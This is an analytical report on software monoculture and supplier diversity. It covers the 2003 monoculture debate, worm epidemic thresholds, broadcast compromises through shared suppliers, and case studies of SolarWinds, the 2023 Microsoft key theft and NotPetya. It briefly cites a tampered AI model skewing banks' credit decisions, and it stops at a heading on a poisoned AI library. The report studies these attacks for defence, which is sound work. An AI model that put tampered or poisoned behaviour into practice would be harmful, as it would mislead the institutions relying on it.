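# Software monoculture and supplier diversity as protection against the joint compromise of institutions

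## What a software monoculture is

In a software monoculture, most systems in a group run the same software for some function and so share its flaws. The group can be the computers in one office or all the ministries, courts and hospitals in a country. Britain's civil service is a fair example, since as many as 99% of civil servants use Microsoft's products for their communications, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). The opposite policy is supplier diversity, which means deliberately using different makers' products for the same function, within one institution or across several.

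In a software monoculture, most machines run the same software, but "most" is imprecise. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a summary of a workshop for the US Air Force, includes any environment where the bulk of the machines run components that look identical, even if only for some services. The security engineer Marcus Ranum objected that real computers are never that alike, since each has its own settings, patches and antivirus files. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that the machines need only share enough vulnerability to cross a critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it. This answers Ranum's objection but gives little help to anyone deciding how much sameness is too much.

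A supplier is whoever makes or runs the software an institution depends on, such as Microsoft for the civil service's email. A compromise occurs when an attacker gains control of a system or its data. An intruder who can read a ministry's mail has compromised the mail server, even if every message still arrives on time.

A common-mode failure happens when one shared cause makes several systems fail together, although their owner counted on each to back up or check the others. For example, if a hospital's two emergency generators share one fuel tank, water in the tank stops both. The hospital assumed the generators were independent, meaning that one's failure makes the other's no more likely. Two independent generators that each fail on one start in a hundred will fail together about once in ten thousand starts, but two that share a tank will fail together every time the fuel is bad.

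### One layer at a time

Institutions depend on several layers of software, and an institution can be uniform at one layer and diverse at another. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Ward (2003) pointed out in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* that Microsoft did not have even a majority in servers. A company at that time could easily have run Windows on every desktop computer and a mixture of operating systems on its servers.

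The operating system is the most familiar layer. Another is the login service, which checks who each employee is and admits that person to everything else. A firm might run Windows, macOS and Linux but still send all its staff through one login service, and whoever controls that service can log in as any employee. Security agents, the programs that watch each machine for intruders, form another layer. In 2024 a fault at CrowdStrike, which makes them, caused a worldwide outage that *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (Zuckerman, 2024) compared to the Irish potato famine. The cloud, meaning computing that institutions rent instead of owning, is also a layer. Nearly every UK public body depends on very large American companies for it, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). AI models are a newer layer. Two ministries with different office software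 may both use assistants built on the same model from one model provider, a company that trains an AI model and supplies it to other organisations.

Encryption standards are an unusual case because everyone shares them deliberately. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key). The attack doesn't affect any system in use, but a break of the full cipher would affect AES users regardless of who made their software.

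Schneider counts a shared standard as a monoculture, but Geer does not. Geer cites attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and blames them on virtually the whole world having relied on a single piece of code to handle the protocol's very complicated specification. Stamp (2004) settles most of this disagreement in *Risks of Monoculture* by explaining that diversity can help against a mistake in an implementation of a standard, but not against a weakness in the standard itself. Geer later shifted attention from Windows to shared implementations such as OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the Heartbleed flaw, as Slashdot reported. An institution that looks only at the brand names on its software will miss this shared code.

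### Compromise, outage and withdrawal

Dependence on one supplier carries three dangers, and public debate tends to run them together.

Britain's most recent alarm was over an outage. On 12 November 2026 a hidden Windows defect made gateway servers for Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, unresponsive under load. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the trigger to three conditions that were each within normal limits but occurred together: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Email stayed down for nearly 20 hours (The Straits Times, *Outlook outage*, 2026), and the disruption reached 74 countries (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). Almost all the trusts that run England's public hospitals lost email.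 Some medical staff went back to paper, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. Microsoft had built separate gateways, yet more than 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding (Komaitis, *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*, 2026). The outage was therefore a large common-mode failure, though no attacker gained control of anything.

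In a withdrawal, the supplier chooses to refuse or restrict a working service. In October 2026 SpaceX limited some of the Starlink satellite internet services that Ukraine's army relies on. Ukrainian forces described dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and said they had cancelled some drone missions (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, first said that the US government decides such limits. After full speed returned on 24 October, he wrote that the company had simply enforced its terms (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026).

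These dangers need different remedies. Everyone notices an outage, so almost any fallback helps, such as paper forms, a telephone line, spare servers, or an account with a second company. Withdrawal is a problem of law and bargaining power, so the protections against it are contract terms, suppliers under the customer's own jurisdiction, and data in formats that a rival's product can read.

Neither set of remedies helps much against a compromise. Staff may not notice the compromise, in which case they won't switch to the fallback. A fallback that runs the same software also has the same vulnerability. Changing supplier afterwards does not undo the theft of files.

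The British debate after the November outage shows how easily different dangers are confused. Ministers pointed to £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, which is more relevant to withdrawal than to outages. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, told Breese that sovereignty really means resilience through diversification. He proposed spreading critical infrastructure over at least a couple more cloud providers so that hospitals and schools could keep working through the next failure. That is a sensible response to outages, but whether it would also stop an intruder is a separate question. This report is about compromise, and outages matter here mainly for what they reveal about shared dependence. The two dangers overlap, since an attacker who controls a supplier can also cut off its customers.

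### How the debate began

The idea that uniform computers are vulnerable to mass attack predates the famous report on it. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that a method for breaking into one computer works on every other with the same configuration. They traced the point to 1989, when researchers looking back at the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine. In January 2002 John Quarterman compared the internet to the cotton fields of the American South before the boll weevil, and Dash (2006) revived the comparison in *Monoculture Considered Harmful*.

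This became a public quarrel with *CyberInsecurity*, which Dan Geer, Quarterman and five other security specialists released on 24 September 2003. The timing helped, because the Blaster worm had infected more than 1.4 million systems in under a month that August, by Stamp's figures. Geer and his colleagues argued that since most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, most were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time, and that Microsoft made matters worse by locking its customers in. They wanted governments to bar any operating system from holding more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, but they did not derive that limit from anything.

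Geer was then chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy with Microsoft among its clients. The day after publication, @stake announced that Geer had left the company two days earlier, before the report came out. It called his part in the report "not sanctioned", according to Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved in his departure. Geer was not persuaded. He had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee on Wednesday, unaware that @stake would give Tuesday as his last day. He also told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and that all had found it "too hot for their position".

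The report could appear biased because its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted Microsoft's rivals Sun and Oracle among its members and added a hostile introduction. Bridis wrote that the association had funded the work. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) reports that Geer denied this and called the report a personal initiative of its seven authors. The dispute matters less than it might because the argument is not specific to Microsoft. According to Ward, Perry Metzger, another of the authors, told reporters at the launch that a world running only Mac OS X would have the same problem.

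### The crop analogy and its limits

The 2003 report relied heavily on a comparison with farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s planted one variety of genetically identical potatoes, and a single rot destroyed the crop. South American farmers traditionally grew many varieties, so no one disease could destroy them all. Schneier (2010), a co-author of the report, retells the story in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* and then explains its flaws. Computers that run the same program still sit behind different firewalls and have different patches, so Ranum had a point. These differences are part of why the Storm worm reached only between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Potato diversity also means hundreds of varieties, while a company that diversifies its software usually ends up with two or three, and Schneier thinks two is little better than one.

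A deeper difference is that attackers, unlike blight, choose their victims. Stamp thinks this strengthens the case for diversity, because a monoculture promises a spectacular result and so draws more attacks. According to Geer, Microsoft's Scott Charney had drawn the opposite conclusion on several occasions before the two debated in 2004, arguing that lessons from random mutation do not apply to a thinking opponent. Geer answered that selection works the same way whatever does the selecting, and that intent only speeds it up.

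That addresses how fast attacks improve, but not how attackers choose their targets. A spy who wants one ministry's files will study whatever software that ministry runs, however rare it is. Planting several varieties protects the harvest as a whole, but offers much less protection to a single plant that somebody has decided to dig up. The analogy therefore works best for worms and other indiscriminate attacks, and worst for an opponent with a short list of targets.

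### Why institutions converge on one supplier

If uniformity is dangerous, it is fair to ask why nearly everyone ends up with it. Mostly because each step towards it is reasonable.

Compatibility is the first reason buyers choose the same software. Geer and colleagues write, "If everyone else can only use Office then so must you." They use a rule of thumb called Metcalfe's law, by which the value of a two-way network grows with the square of its number of users. Doubling the number of people on email, for example, quadruples the possible exchanges. A buyer who picks an unusual product gives up part of that value.

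Staffing and training needs also encourage monoculture. When all systems are alike, they are easier to manage, staff need less retraining when they change departments, and the cost of a course is spread over more people, as Schneider notes. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchase and maintenance, rather than buying as many types as they can in case a design defect grounds one of them.

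Large buyers also benefit from purchasing in bulk, which can improve security as well as lower prices. The US Air Force chose one standard configuration of Windows and used its buying power to make vendors deliver computers with it already installed. The time it took to patch its network fell from 57 days to less than 72 hours, according to Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007).

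Once an institution has converged on a platform, switching costs keep it there. Its documents are in one company's formats, and it would have to rewrite its in-house applications for another platform. Continental Airlines considered switching after the Slammer worm disrupted its operations in 2003. Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWeek the question "came down to economics", because each extra platform needs its own specialists (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

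Stamp calls the result a tragedy of the commons. More variety would make the internet as a whole safer, but a buyer who adds variety pays for it alone, while most of the benefit goes to others.

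## Why one compromise can reach every institution that shares a supplier

Geer and colleagues thought that an attack on computers could threaten a whole society in only two ways. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or it could spread from machine to machine in what they called a cascade failure. They worried less about unique targets, because defenders know where those are and can concentrate on protecting them.

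A big supplier today fits both descriptions. It is a single known target, and an attacker who captures it can go on to thousands of customers. The 2003 argument was mostly about worms, but it also covers suppliers if its premises are stated a little more broadly:

1. The systems share a flaw, or one party controls them all.
2. The attacker can reach them all.
3. The attacker can reuse one attack at little extra cost.
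4. The attack spreads faster than defenders respond.
5. Losing many institutions together does more harm than losing them one by one.

If all five hold, institutions that share a supplier are in more danger than a look at each one's own defences would suggest.

### Contagion and broadcast

A compromise can spread by contagion, in which machines infect one another, or by broadcast, in which the supplier's own update, login or administration channel carries the attack.

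The Slammer worm of January 2003 is a simple example of contagion. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, explain how it worked:

1. An infected machine picked an internet address at random.
2. It sent that address a single packet of 404 bytes.
3. If the address belonged to a computer running an unpatched copy of SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, the packet overran part of the computer's memory and made it run the worm's code.
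4. The new victim began picking addresses too.

Such an attack can spread without anyone directing it. Geer wrote in *Monoculture* that it spreads most easily when all platforms are exactly alike, because it then only has to find machines it has not yet attacked.

Broadcast works differently:

1. The attacker breaks into the supplier, perhaps through an employee's account.
2. The attacker alters something the supplier sends out or controls, such as the next software update, the service that vouches for users when they log in, or the console from which engineers manage customers' machines.
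3. Customers' computers accept the change because it comes from a company they trust.
4. The attacker decides which customers to spy on, rob or shut down.

An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach each of its customers directly, without having to spread from one customer to another. Spies did this in 2020 through SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, considers the same danger for companies that supply AI models to banks. A model that an attacker had tampered with could make bad credit decisions for weeks before the losses were large enough for a supervisor to measure.

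### Shared flaws and reachable machines

Marcus Ranum objected that computers running the same software still differ in their settings and patches, which counts against the first premise. Dave Aucsmith made a similar point in *Monoculture* about the variety of firewalls and antivirus programs used around a standard core.

Those outer defences stop many worms, but the core still matters. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) quotes a study of the 2003 Blaster worm that concluded a more diverse operating-system market would have left fewer machines open to infection. Aucsmith's objection is much weaker against broadcast, because administrators set their firewalls to let the supplier's updates in. If the supplier can run commands on its customers' machines, an attacker who takes over the supplier needs no flaw in those machines.

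Many computers sit on internal networks that outsiders can't contact directly, but attackers can reach them by other paths. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues compared four networks over which malicious programs spread: internet addresses, administrator accounts that work on several machines, email address books, and the messages people actually exchange. The Nimda worm of 2001 could use the first two, so it could enter a company through a web server and then copy itself from disk to disk behind the firewall. Geer and colleagues counted five vulnerabilities that it could exploit.

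A fully isolated network would escape all this. It still has to get its updates from somewhere, though.

### What a reusable attack is worth

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. That is expensive, but using the exploit again is cheap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

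value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose a criminal earns 10 cents from each victim, and an exploit for a product with 10 million users costs $500,000. The attack brings in $1 million, for a profit of $500,000. Attacking a product with 10,000 users would bring in only $1,000, so the exploit would have to cost less than that to be worth building. Carlini and colleagues expect exploits for small products to be cheaper, but not a thousand times cheaper. This is why criminals have mostly left small products alone, though AI that finds flaws cheaply could make them profitable to attack.

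Records of real attacks also show that attackers strongly prefer to reuse exploits. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) report that attacks on the web were limited to about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Their model, which they tested on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec, predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit one vulnerability per version of a program and move to another only when the first is no longer profitable. That can take a long time, since a study they cite found that patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If a constant share of the remaining systems is patched each week, half are still vulnerable after nearly eight weeks.

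Compromising a shared supplier can give an attacker access to many institutions, but the attacker still needs people to search each one, because every institution keeps different secrets in different places. This limits how much the attacker can gain. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers have almost never managed to compromise many institutions and also exploit each one thoroughly. A spy agency with access to 5,000 organisations could not have read all their mail.

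An attacker that reaches many organisations through a shared supplier might not need to read all their data. It could pick the 50 organisations it cared about most, and if it only wanted to wipe or encrypt files, it wouldn't have to read anything. Reading the data is also getting easier. Carlini and colleagues had a language model search the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and without human help it found an executive's affair with another employee.

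A large user base attracts defenders as well as attackers. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, models this as a game in which users choose between two platforms and hackers choose which to attack. Call the platforms' market shares s₁ and s₂, and let v₁ and v₂ be the chances that an attack on each succeeds. In equilibrium,

s₁ / s₂ = √(v₂ / v₁)

A platform with 80% of the market has four times its rival's share, so the rival must be 16 times as vulnerable. Arce concludes that the leader has to keep spending more on security to hold its position.

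The direction of the formula's prediction is believable, but the size isn't. Arce gives Windows about 91% of the PC market and the Mac 7.5%, so by the formula Macs should have been nearly 150 times as vulnerable as Windows machines. But Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a specialist who saw no big difference between recent versions of the two. Market share depends on a lot besides security.

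An earlier model by Adam O'Donnell, from 2008, takes market shares as given and asks when criminals would start attacking Macs. In one example, summarised by Arce, Macs have 4% of the market and Windows has 85%. If Macs block 80% of attacks, criminals should attack only Windows until it blocks more than 99%. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports O'Donnell's finding that Macs become worth attacking at around 16% of the market if PC antivirus software catches about 80% of malware. The arithmetic works if Macs have no antivirus software, because the PC software misses a fifth of malware, and a fifth of the other 84% of the market is roughly 16%. If PC antivirus software caught 90%, the tipping point would fall to about 9%.

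A minority product is therefore safer partly because the majority product is a better target, and it loses that protection as the majority product becomes more secure. For the majority product, extra investment by both attackers and defenders should make successful attacks rarer but larger. All these models describe criminals who want as many victims as possible, so they are of little use for understanding a government that wants one particular ministry's files.

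### Whether defenders can keep up

Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were filtering it within an hour, which relieved their networks but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had warned of very fast worms the year before Slammer. Later, *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues) simulated a version of Slammer that started with a list of every vulnerable machine. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

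Yet major worms have become rare. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a list of 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, of which 13 came before 2005 and only two after 2009. Halstead and Righetti distrust the list's damage figures but think the decline is real, and they credit email filters and better patching. After Microsoft changed the default update setting for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%.

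This is strong evidence that defenders can win, but they won by fixing flaws in advance, not by getting faster at stopping a worm that was already spreading. The two late exceptions, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared in 2017 within three months of a public leak of exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for anyone writing a worm is getting an exploit that powerful. An attacker who has one, for a flaw that many machines have not patched, can still spread a worm faster than people can respond.

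Balthrop and colleagues propose throttling, which limits how many new machines a computer can contact in a given time. This might help, and it looks much cheaper than buying a second operating system. The Nimda worm tried to contact about 400 new machines a second, while a normal computer contacts new web servers at most about once a second. A limit at the normal rate would have slowed the worm by a factor of 400, so a day's spread would have taken more than a year.

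Throttling does nothing against broadcast, however, because a malicious update travels at the same pace as a genuine one. Automatic updating makes broadcast worse, since a system that brings a security fix to 90% of machines can bring an attacker's code to the same machines.

### When contagion dies out

Contagion can fizzle out if too few machines are susceptible. Let R be the number of machines that each infected machine would infect if all of them were susceptible. If only a share s is susceptible, each infected machine infects R × s others on average. The outbreak shrinks when

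R × s < 1, or equivalently s < 1/R

With R = 10, an infected machine would infect 10 others if every machine ran the vulnerable product. If only 8% run it, each infected machine infects 0.8 others on average. A hundred infections then lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51, and the worm dies out after about 500 in all. If 12% run it, a hundred infections lead to 120 more, then 144, and the outbreak grows until it starts to run out of vulnerable machines. For the worm to die out without spreading widely, the share must be below 10%.

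The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed looks weak by this measure, because with s at one half, only worms with R below 2 would die out.

Scott Charney of Microsoft made a harsher version of this point when he debated Geer in 2004. He said Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still affected the whole network's performance. To prevent that, he said, people would have to diversify operating systems "not into two but into millions" (Fisher, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, 2004).

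Charney's "millions" is about right for Slammer. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so a copy found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. A copy that ran at that rate for an hour would find about 250. To bring that below one, the vulnerable population would have to shrink from 75,000 machines to about 300. Had every address held a computer, it would have taken more than 14 million equally common platforms to stop the worm. (Slammer's copies soon got in each other's way, so this overstates its later growth.)

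Software diversity slows a worm that guesses addresses, because its infections take twice as long to double when there are half as many targets. That would have given defenders hours against Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes, but it gives them very little time against a worm as fast as Slammer. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, and warned that less popular software had become a workable target too.

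The threshold also assumes that machines contact one another more or less evenly. In a scale-free network, a few machines, the hubs, have an enormous number of connections and most have hardly any. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* argues that the standard epidemic picture fails there. A worm that reaches a hub can spread from it even when the average machine infects fewer than one other. Protecting machines at random does little good because it leaves most of the hubs exposed. But when Balthrop and colleagues measured their four networks, they found that many of the networks that matter for viruses are not scale-free.

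Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, tested diversity on a simulated scale-free network of 12,000 nodes in 2004. They made 1% of the nodes vulnerable, released an attack that affected only those, and counted how many nodes ended up disconnected. They then repeated the test in 1% steps up to 100%. When the vulnerable nodes were placed at random, the damage rose steadily until 43% of nodes ran the vulnerable product, at which point the network abruptly broke up. When the best-connected nodes were given the vulnerable product first, the network broke up at about 17%.

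These figures show how much of the network stays connected after an attack. They are not thresholds for R, because an outbreak can infect thousands of machines without breaking the network apart. Gorman and colleagues caution against treating the results as "hard numbers". The difference between 43% and 17% is still useful because it illustrates how a modest share of the market can be dangerous if it consists of the routers or login servers that everything else goes through.

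Sean Gorman asked a network operators' mailing list whether diversity was practical. One person replied that if ten products each had 10% of the market, an attacker who couldn't tell which one a target used would fail nine times out of ten, and each failure could trigger an alarm. The same person thought such a market would never exist because of "vendor lock in".

### Why broadcast has no threshold

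A broadcast attack reaches each institution directly through the shared supplier, so it does not depend on one victim infecting the next. If an attacker controls the updates of a supplier that serves 8% of institutions, the attacker can reach that whole 8%. Cutting the supplier's share from 50% to 8% reduces the number of victims in proportion, but there is no share below which the attack dies out.

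The table compares the two routes for R = 10, assuming that machines contact one another at random and that every customer installs the malicious update. For contagion, the fraction z of susceptible machines that the worm eventually infects satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rsz).

| Share running the product | Machines lost to contagion | Machines lost to broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| 20% | about 16% | 20% |
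| 12% | about 4% | 12% |
| 8% | almost none | 8% |

A limit on each supplier's share can therefore stop some worms altogether, but it only caps the damage from a captured supplier.

Dividing institutions among several suppliers limits how many a single compromise can reach, but raises the chance that some will be compromised. Suppose 100 ministries use one supplier, which has a 1% chance of compromise each year. On average, one ministry a year is lost. If they are split evenly among four suppliers, each with the same 1% chance, the average loss is still one ministry a year. If the suppliers are independent, the chance of losing all 100 in the same year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to nearly 4%. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) finds, more generally, that diversity can raise security,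 lower it or make no difference, depending on the conditions.

Adding more customers to the same supplier doesn't spread the risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial firms whose AI agents all depend on one provider, and finds that the minimum level of systemic risk rises as reliance becomes more concentrated. It argues that regulators should supervise such providers directly and cap reliance on them, because no single customer can fix the problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that no single firm can fully see the problem. A bank may have a sensible plan to switch providers in an emergency without knowing that its competitors plan to switch to the same one.

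### Why it is worse to lose many at once

The ministries example illustrates the best objection to supplier diversity. If four suppliers produce the same average loss as one, it isn't obvious why anyone should pay for four.

Whether sharing one supplier is worse than using several depends on how harm grows with the number of institutions lost at the same time. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital and specialists can come in to help, but neither is possible if every hospital in the region fails. Suppose that 100 ministries share one supplier, that the supplier has a 1% chance each year of a compromise that disables them all, and that harm grows with the square of the number lost together. The expected harm is then 1% of 100², or 100 units a year. If the ministries are split evenly among four suppliers with the same risk, each independent of the others, it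 is about 26. If harm grew only in proportion to the number lost, the expected harm would be the same in both cases.

There is some evidence that harm grows faster than vendor criticality. In Leytes's simulation of 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, the most critical group of vendors scored about 3.1 times as high on criticality as the middle group, but a compromise among them caused about 8.3 times the average loss, which is nearly the square of the criticality ratio. However, the data are synthetic, and the model's rules already let trouble spread from bank to bank, so such a result was likely. Leytes also works for NICE Actimize, a vendor in this market, and warns against reading the numbers as a forecast.

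In real cases, the harm from a shared compromise can exceed the sum of the harms to each institution or roughly equal it, depending on what the attacker does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing across the United States for weeks. Patients could not easily switch to another pharmacy, because so many had lost the same service. It also describes the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, which affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 90 million people. Most of the harm from that theft was probably just the sum of the separate losses, since someone whose records were stolen from one organisation was not much worse off because others had lost records too.

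Avoiding joint compromise matters most when institutions are supposed to check one another. An attacker who can alter a finance ministry's accounts still has to get past the auditors. If the auditors' systems depend on the same compromised supplier, the attacker can also alter the evidence they would use to find the fraud.

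## What past incidents of shared compromise and failure show

Institutions that are supposed to check one another have lost secrets through a shared supplier. In the spring of 2023, spies linked to China used one stolen Microsoft key to read email at the US State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, which oversees both departments. All three kept their email with Microsoft.

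Investigators have studied this case and a few others closely enough to count how many customers a compromised supplier exposed and how many of them were harmed. Often, far fewer were harmed than exposed.

### SolarWinds and the tainted update

SolarWinds' network-management program is called Orion. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack on it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives the sequence:

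1. By January 2019 at the latest, the attackers were inside the company's systems, where they studied how it built its software.
2. In October 2019 they did a test run, to see whether they could slip code of their own into Orion.
3. The versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained their backdoor, a hidden way in.
4. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded those versions.

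The attackers added the backdoor while an automated system was turning Orion's source code, the text that its programmers write, into a finished program. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first release that contained it.

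SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers, or fewer than one in 180 of those who had downloaded the backdoor. Some customers never installed the version they had downloaded, and others had put it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The attackers followed up only a small fraction of the rest. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure, and it based its estimate on a sample of internet address lookups. But CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, also found in a joint statement with the FBI and others that far fewer than 18,000 customers had suffered further intrusion. At that point the agencies had identified fewer than ten parts of the federal government among the victims.

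Keeping a server off the internet thus protected it from this backdoor just as well as buying a rival product would have, and cost much less. Most of the other customers escaped because the attackers were not interested in them. A rival product would have given less protection to a ministry that did interest the attackers, since they were willing to prepare for more than a year.

### The stolen Microsoft key

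The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, explains how one key could open so many mailboxes. When someone logs in to an online service, the login system issues a token that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. A secret signing key marks each token as genuine, so anyone who holds the key can forge a token for any user.

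Microsoft had designed separate login systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. The spies had a consumer key from 2016, which should have been useless against a government department. But Microsoft had created a single list of valid keys for both systems, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the code that told the two kinds apart. Its mail service therefore accepted passes forged with the consumer key for organisations' mailboxes too. The key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

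The key was also too old. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand and had planned to retire this one in March 2021. But that year, after the manual procedure contributed to a major cloud outage, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether as a precaution against further outages, which left it more open to a compromise.

The spies entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the State Department detected it on 15 June, a month after the first known break-in. The department detected it because its security team had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.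 Microsoft cancelled the key nine days after the detection, but when the inquiry ended the company still did not know how the spies had obtained it.

That one cancellation protected every customer at once, which is an advantage of having a single supplier. The spies turned almost immediately to phishing (tricking people into giving up access) to get back into the same mailboxes. A different mail supplier for the House of Representatives would have made this key useless there, but would not have stopped the phishing.

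Microsoft believes that the spies chose to limit the operation, weighing the value of each mailbox against the risk of discovery. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each victim has an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is about 20% with 22 victims and more than 99% with 500. Because detection by one victim can end the whole operation, a spy who has compromised a shared supplier has a strong reason to use it sparingly, but an attacker who wants to cause damage quickly does not.

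### NotPetya, a broadcast followed by a worm

NotPetya, released in June 2017, looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. It was first sent to many machines at once, then spread from machine to machine as a worm. *The MeDoc Connection*, by Cisco Talos, a security team that helped with the investigation, traces all the installations the team studied to updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80% of Ukrainian businesses.

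Attackers had stolen an administrator's password at the program's maker and put a backdoor into three updates, the first on 14 April. The backdoor contacted a server for instructions every two minutes. It also collected the official registration number of each company whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could tell whose machine they were in. For more than ten weeks, the attackers could have chosen their victims as carefully as the SolarWinds spies did later. Instead, on 27 June, they used the backdoor to deliver NotPetya over about three hours and 20 minutes.

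According to Microsoft (2017), the worm then stole passwords from each infected machine and used them to log in to others on the same network. It also exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed in March. Patching blocked the exploits but not the logins with stolen passwords, so the worm could use one unpatched computer with an administrator's password in its memory to bring down patched machines on the same network.

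Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected outside those three hours and 20 minutes. This suggests that NotPetya reached most companies through M.E.Doc, then spread as a worm mainly within each company's network. Those networks crossed borders, and Microsoft saw infections in 64 countries besides Ukraine.

Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine alone. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. Heritage Valley had no obvious use for the Ukrainian tax software that first spread the malware. In a later lawsuit, it alleged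 that the malware had come through a network link to Nuance, its supplier of dictation software.

Counts of infected machines are less reliable. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives Microsoft's figure of fewer than 20,000, over 70% of them in Ukraine. Microsoft could only count machines that sent it telemetry, and its figure must be far too low, because the chairman of the shipping company Maersk said in 2018 that Maersk alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs.

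Several things limited the damage. The attackers stopped the distribution themselves and restored the update server's settings. NotPetya restarted each computer between 10 and 60 minutes after infecting it, which left little time to spread from that machine. Some companies also cut their own connections. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes a Microsoft executive who recalled having "seconds to make the decision".

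In this case, diversity of operating systems would have helped more than diversity of accounting software. A company with different accounting software avoided the tainted update but could still catch the worm from a business partner. A company that ran M.E.Doc on one Windows machine and did everything else on Linux would have lost only that machine.

### A poisoned AI library

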